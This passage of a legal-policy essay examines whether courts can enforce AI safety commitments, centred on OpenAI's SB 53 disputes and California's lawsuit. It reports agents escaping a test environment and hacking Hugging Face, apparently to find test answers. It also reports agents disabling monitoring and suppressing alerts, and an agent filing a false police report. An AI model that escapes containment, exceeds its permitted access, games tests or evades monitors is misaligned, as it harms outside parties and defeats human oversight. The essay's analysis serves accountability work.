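The mathematics behind these rules comes from JCGM 106, a guide by a joint committee of international measurement bodies (JCGM, 2012). JCGM 106 calls the risk of a false pass "consumer's risk" and the risk of a false fail "producer's risk". According to the guide, choosing the limits is a business or policy decision. The、method is restricted to items with a single measurable property, defined well enough to have essentially one true value, whose measurement uncertainty can be expressed as a probability. A rate of unexplained errors meets those conditions fairly well, but a tendency to deceive does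 not.

### The inputs nobody can yet supply for alignment

Setting a pass line for a model's tendency to deceive or sabotage first requires an agreed definition of what to count, and there isn't one. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that much safety research relies on the principle that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it". Fairness researchers do have numerical tests, and although they argue about them, some are written into regulations. A legislature could define narrow events, such as a model disabling a monitor without permission, but the list would cover only the forms of misalignment that someone had thought of.

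Nobody knows the detection rate for hidden aims that arise on their own, because the known rates come from planted flaws. Auditors also don't know how often their methods would flag a sound frontier model, because there are no frontier models whose true aims have already been established. Nor is there a base rate for setting the prior probability that a model has hidden aims, since nobody knows how many past models had hidden aims that were never discovered.

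We also do not know how well a model's behaviour under test predicts its behaviour elsewhere, and we cannot find out by running more tests of the same kind. Random checks on the model's real work could help, at least with faults common enough to show up.

The cost ratio is also missing, but science cannot supply it, because it depends on how much a society values early access to a useful model compared with protection from a dangerous one. A legislature could set the ratio, but no current American or European law on frontier models states one. Whoever applies a word such as "acceptable" therefore has to choose a ratio, usually without saying so.

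Developers have some of the simpler inputs but seldom publish them. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. None of the documents gave the information about correlated tests that a reader needs to correct the count. A law could require those figures, along with the number of versions tested and the detection rate on planted flaws, with little extra work for a developer that had already done the testing.

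A court can sometimes manage without an exact prior by asking which priors would change the verdict. If an audit catches 75% of flaws and raises no false alarms, a model with a clean result passes a 1% line only if the prior probability of danger was below 3.9%, and a 4.8% line only if it was below 16.7%. The judge then only has to decide whether the prior is above or below the relevant figure. If credible experts disagree about that and she cannot choose between them, the side with the burden of persuasion loses.

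## Enforcement against OpenAI in California

In 2026, OpenAI's safety documents became the first real test of whether hedged findings can lead to a legal verdict. In February and again in September, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. California's attorney general sued the company in November, but under older, broader laws. No court has ruled on any of these accusations, although the two sides agree on some of the facts.

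### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High"

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and carries out long tasks. Under the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" cyber capability if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the search for software flaws that attackers can use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first model the company treated as High in this area. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but it could not rule that out.

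The company had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills. It chose a benchmark for each skill and set a threshold on each benchmark.

| Skill | Benchmark | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding advanced exploits | Professional "capture the flag" contests, where the model must retrieve hidden text | About the same | About the same |
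| Running an attack from start to finish | Cyber Range, a set of 15 simulated scenarios | Solved 8 | Solved 12 |
| Attacking consistently | CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds. OpenAI considers passing them necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the contests use scripted attack paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and Cyber Range lacks the defences of a hardened target. Irregular, an outside security firm, also tested the model on a separate set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model solved none of them.

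Part of the evidence was weak. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. If CVE-Bench was the deciding measure, the two models differed by only about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be due to chance. The improvement on Cyber Range was much larger, though a scenario there counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 tries.

### What the High rating required

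OpenAI added safeguards against people who might misuse the model for cyberattacks. The dispute was about different safeguards, meant to protect against the model itself deceiving staff or sabotaging research while working inside the company.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, claimed that the High rating triggered these misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI had apparently not put them in place. If so, OpenAI broke its own framework, which SB 53 requires large developers to follow. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

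OpenAI had raised the problem itself in a note in the system card. It had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could support either of two readings:

- **High cyber capability is enough.** OpenAI needs the safeguards for any internal deployment of a model with that rating.
- **The model must also have long-range autonomy.** OpenAI needs the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently over long periods. The company says it always meant this.

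On the first reading, OpenAI would have had trouble defending itself. It monitored its staff's use of the model, but not in real time, and the card concedes that this would not be enough for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment.

Under the second reading, the case depends on a capability that nobody can measure well. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy" in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. But OpenAI acknowledges in the card that it had no robust test for this capability. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not show that the new one lacked the ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the framework ambiguous.

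OpenAI could not rule out either High cyber capability or long-range autonomy, yet it treated the model as having the first and lacking the second. This is partly defensible, because the model had passed three cyber tests and had shown no comparable sign of autonomy. But the lack of a good test is a poor reason to assume that a capability is absent, and the framework's critics could fairly ask why doubt led OpenAI to assume the capability in only one of the two cases.

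A judge would have to decide which reading of the document is correct, because the burden of persuasion resolves only doubts about facts. California courts interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which by analogy would favour the Midas Project. Courts also hesitate to penalise someone under a rule that gave no fair warning, which would favour OpenAI, though the company would struggle to claim surprise at a rule it wrote. If the judge chose OpenAI's reading, the attorney general would then have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, and would probably lose.

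The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before releasing the model. This is its best point, because a developer that can explain what it meant after a critic objects has much less reason to write clearly. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

### Whether the July models were "Critical"

In July, AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

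OpenAI does not deny that this happened. It announced the incident on July 21 and published a report on August 26. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, while Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true, because each company was apparently talking about its own customers. Anyone who read only OpenAI's statement could easily have missed the access that Hugging Face reported.

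Several safety experts said the models had crossed "Critical", the highest threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). A model meets the cyber definition if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when a person gives it only a general goal. If a model reaches this threshold, the framework commits OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

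Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the models met the definition of Critical on a plain reading. But he acknowledged that the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face qualified. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish what it learned.

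An attack on a real company is much better evidence of what a model can do than a benchmark score, but it did not settle the classification. Someone still had to decide how severe a flaw must be and how well Hugging Face had defended its servers. In September OpenAI rated a later model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical for cyber capability, but that does not establish how it should have rated the July models.

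The attack made OpenAI's February argument harder to repeat. Johnston said that a model that could hack Hugging Face clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI had to apply the misalignment safeguards even under its own reading of the framework. OpenAI could perhaps answer that two and a half days of joint work by hundreds of agents does not show how long any one of them can work alone. The attack is also weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model.

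In July, Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment. By then, OpenAI had published a separate document to satisfy regulators, so a lawyer for the company could also argue that SB 53 made only the newer document binding.

### The missing risk tiers

That newer document is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May. Its section on risk tiers lists four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI committed to assess each new model in all four and assign it a tier from one to three. The tier determines which safeguards the company must apply.

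In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by leaving the tiers out of three releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra. Forlini likewise reports that none of the system cards mentions the tiers or has a section on any of the four categories.

OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and said the newer framework explains how its practices align with particular regulations. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI's answer is weakest on loss of control, the category closest to alignment, because according to the Midas Project the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment for it.

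Anyone can check whether a system card states a tier. To find a violation, a court would also need to know whether OpenAI promised to publish the tiers or only to assign them. If it promised only to assign them, the court would need to know whether it had done so without publishing them. OpenAI has the records that would show this, and in the replies that Forlini quotes, the company does not say whether it assigned tiers privately.

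None of this requires a judge to decide how likely Astra is to escape human control. But OpenAI could comply by adding "tier one" to each card, and hardly anyone outside the company could tell whether that was the right tier.

### Why SB 53 may not cover the Hugging Face attack

The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is unsurprising given the act's definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds of event it lists, including loss of control, require death, injury or other actual harm. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

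OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there is no report that they injured anyone, and the known damage is far below the act's billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophe. Only the deception clause arguably applies. The exception for tests might not cover the agents' conduct, because their test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The state would still have had to show that escaping a sealed environment counts as deceiving the developer, and that the escape demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

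State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that choosing the narrower law was a mistake. The attack supports his view, at least on reporting. A law meant to give officials early warning should probably cover a model that escapes and attacks another company, even if nobody gets hurt.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its commercial company on November 16. The suit does not seem to depend on SB 53. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a civil code section on public nuisance, but not SB 53, and the detailed list of claims in *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) includes no claim under that act.

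The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It gives the state some advantages over SB 53's narrower ban on misleading statements. The state generally has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that the statement concerned a catastrophic risk.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. One of these policies was the Preparedness Framework's call for continuous monitoring, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted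 news report.

According to the complaint, OpenAI itself says it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. This may be the state's most useful fact, because if OpenAI had promised constant oversight, a judge could compare that promise with the delay without knowing anything about the models' aims.

Bonta's suit also cites OpenAI's own findings as evidence, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. In later research, it found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other developers will have noticed the suit's use of these findings, and may publish less about their own failures.

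The nuisance claim is more ambitious. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. In California, a public nuisance must be substantial and unreasonable, which courts decide partly by weighing the seriousness of the harm against the usefulness of the conduct. This is close to the "unreasonable risk" question in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, so the state could end up asking a judge to apply much the same test under a nineteenth-century code.

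OpenAI would probably fail if it argued that the legislature has already decided, in SB 53, what developers owe the public. The California Supreme Court held in 1999 that another statute blocks an unfair competition claim only if it bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. Although SB 53 does not require developers to report every escape, it does not permit escapes.

The state wants a court order against the alleged practices, repayment of money obtained through them, surrender of profits, and a penalty of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total at most $400,000. But courts can count every misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per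 violation.

OpenAI responded publicly to the suit as a whole rather than to each allegation. A spokesperson said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the company as saying that it had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent report, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

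The objection that OpenAI was singled out has some merit. Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had separately sued OpenAI and four other developers under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) mentions, among other incidents, a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. The news story it cites attributes the report to an Anthropic model. But a problem shared by the whole industry would not make OpenAI's statements about its own monitoring any more accurate.

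### The 80 incidents and the withheld records

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The significance of the gap depends on what OpenAI counted. Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) notes that the 80 were not necessarily successful attacks on outsiders. An agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and one that broke into a hospital could each count as one loss of control. OpenAI may not have had a duty to publish every incident, but publishing only some could mislead readers who took the list to be complete.

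Bonta's office served a subpoena on September 30. The office alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of, and replied with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to share information. The subpoena and the lawsuit are matters of record, but the claim that OpenAI withheld material it had to produce is still only an allegation.

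The dispute shows a limit of the idea that the government can carry the burden of persuasion as long as the developer carries the burden of production. Nearly seven weeks after the subpoena, the state filed its suit "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for facts that a party believes but does not know first-hand. The California Attorney General could state the number of incidents because OpenAI had supplied it, but apparently could not describe most of them.

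The complaint also tries to use the missing evidence against OpenAI, claiming in a passage Boone quotes that the "true extent" of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's lack of transparency. A gap in the records does not prove wrongdoing, but it may still hurt OpenAI's case, because California law lets a judge or jury take into account that a party deliberately suppressed evidence. The state can now also seek records through pretrial discovery, in which a judge can order OpenAI to hand them over and punish a refusal.

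### Which questions a court could answer

| Question | What would settle it | Who has it | Position so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the three system cards state risk tiers? | The cards | Everyone | They did not, according to Forlini |
| Did OpenAI assign tiers privately? | Internal risk assessments | OpenAI | Not public |
| Did a High cyber rating alone require misalignment safeguards? | A judge's reading of the framework | Everyone | Disputed |
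| Did GPT-5.3-Codex have long-range autonomy? | A reliable test | Nobody | OpenAI saw no sign of it in proxy tests |
| Were the July models Critical? | Details of the attack and a clearer definition | OpenAI and Hugging Face have the details | OpenAI did not say when asked in July |
| Did OpenAI watch its tests as closely as it told the public? | Monitoring logs and staff messages | OpenAI | The state alleges that it did not |
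| Was testing such models unreasonably dangerous? | A judgment about harm, usefulness and precautions | OpenAI has much of the evidence | No ruling |

The questions about documents and conduct can be answered, though OpenAI may have to be forced to provide some of the answers. A court could also answer the question about unreasonable danger, but mainly because the agents attacked someone. Without the attack, the state's evidence would have been that OpenAI could not rule out High capability in its system card and saw no sign of long-range autonomy. It is hard to see how a judge could have found a public nuisance on that evidence.

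Even a good case may be decided too late to have any effect. A commenter on Vinyas's post doubts that the suit will move fast enough unless the state asks for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until trial. OpenAI will probably have replaced the July models long before a verdict. An order about how the company monitors its tests could still be useful, because it would apply to whatever models OpenAI was testing by then. Vinyas finds California's request for such an order somewhat vague, and notes that other states' suits against OpenAI ask courts to stop the development of new models until third parties have verified adequate safeguards. Granting that request would in effect make OpenAI prove its safeguards before developing new models, which no American legislature has yet required.
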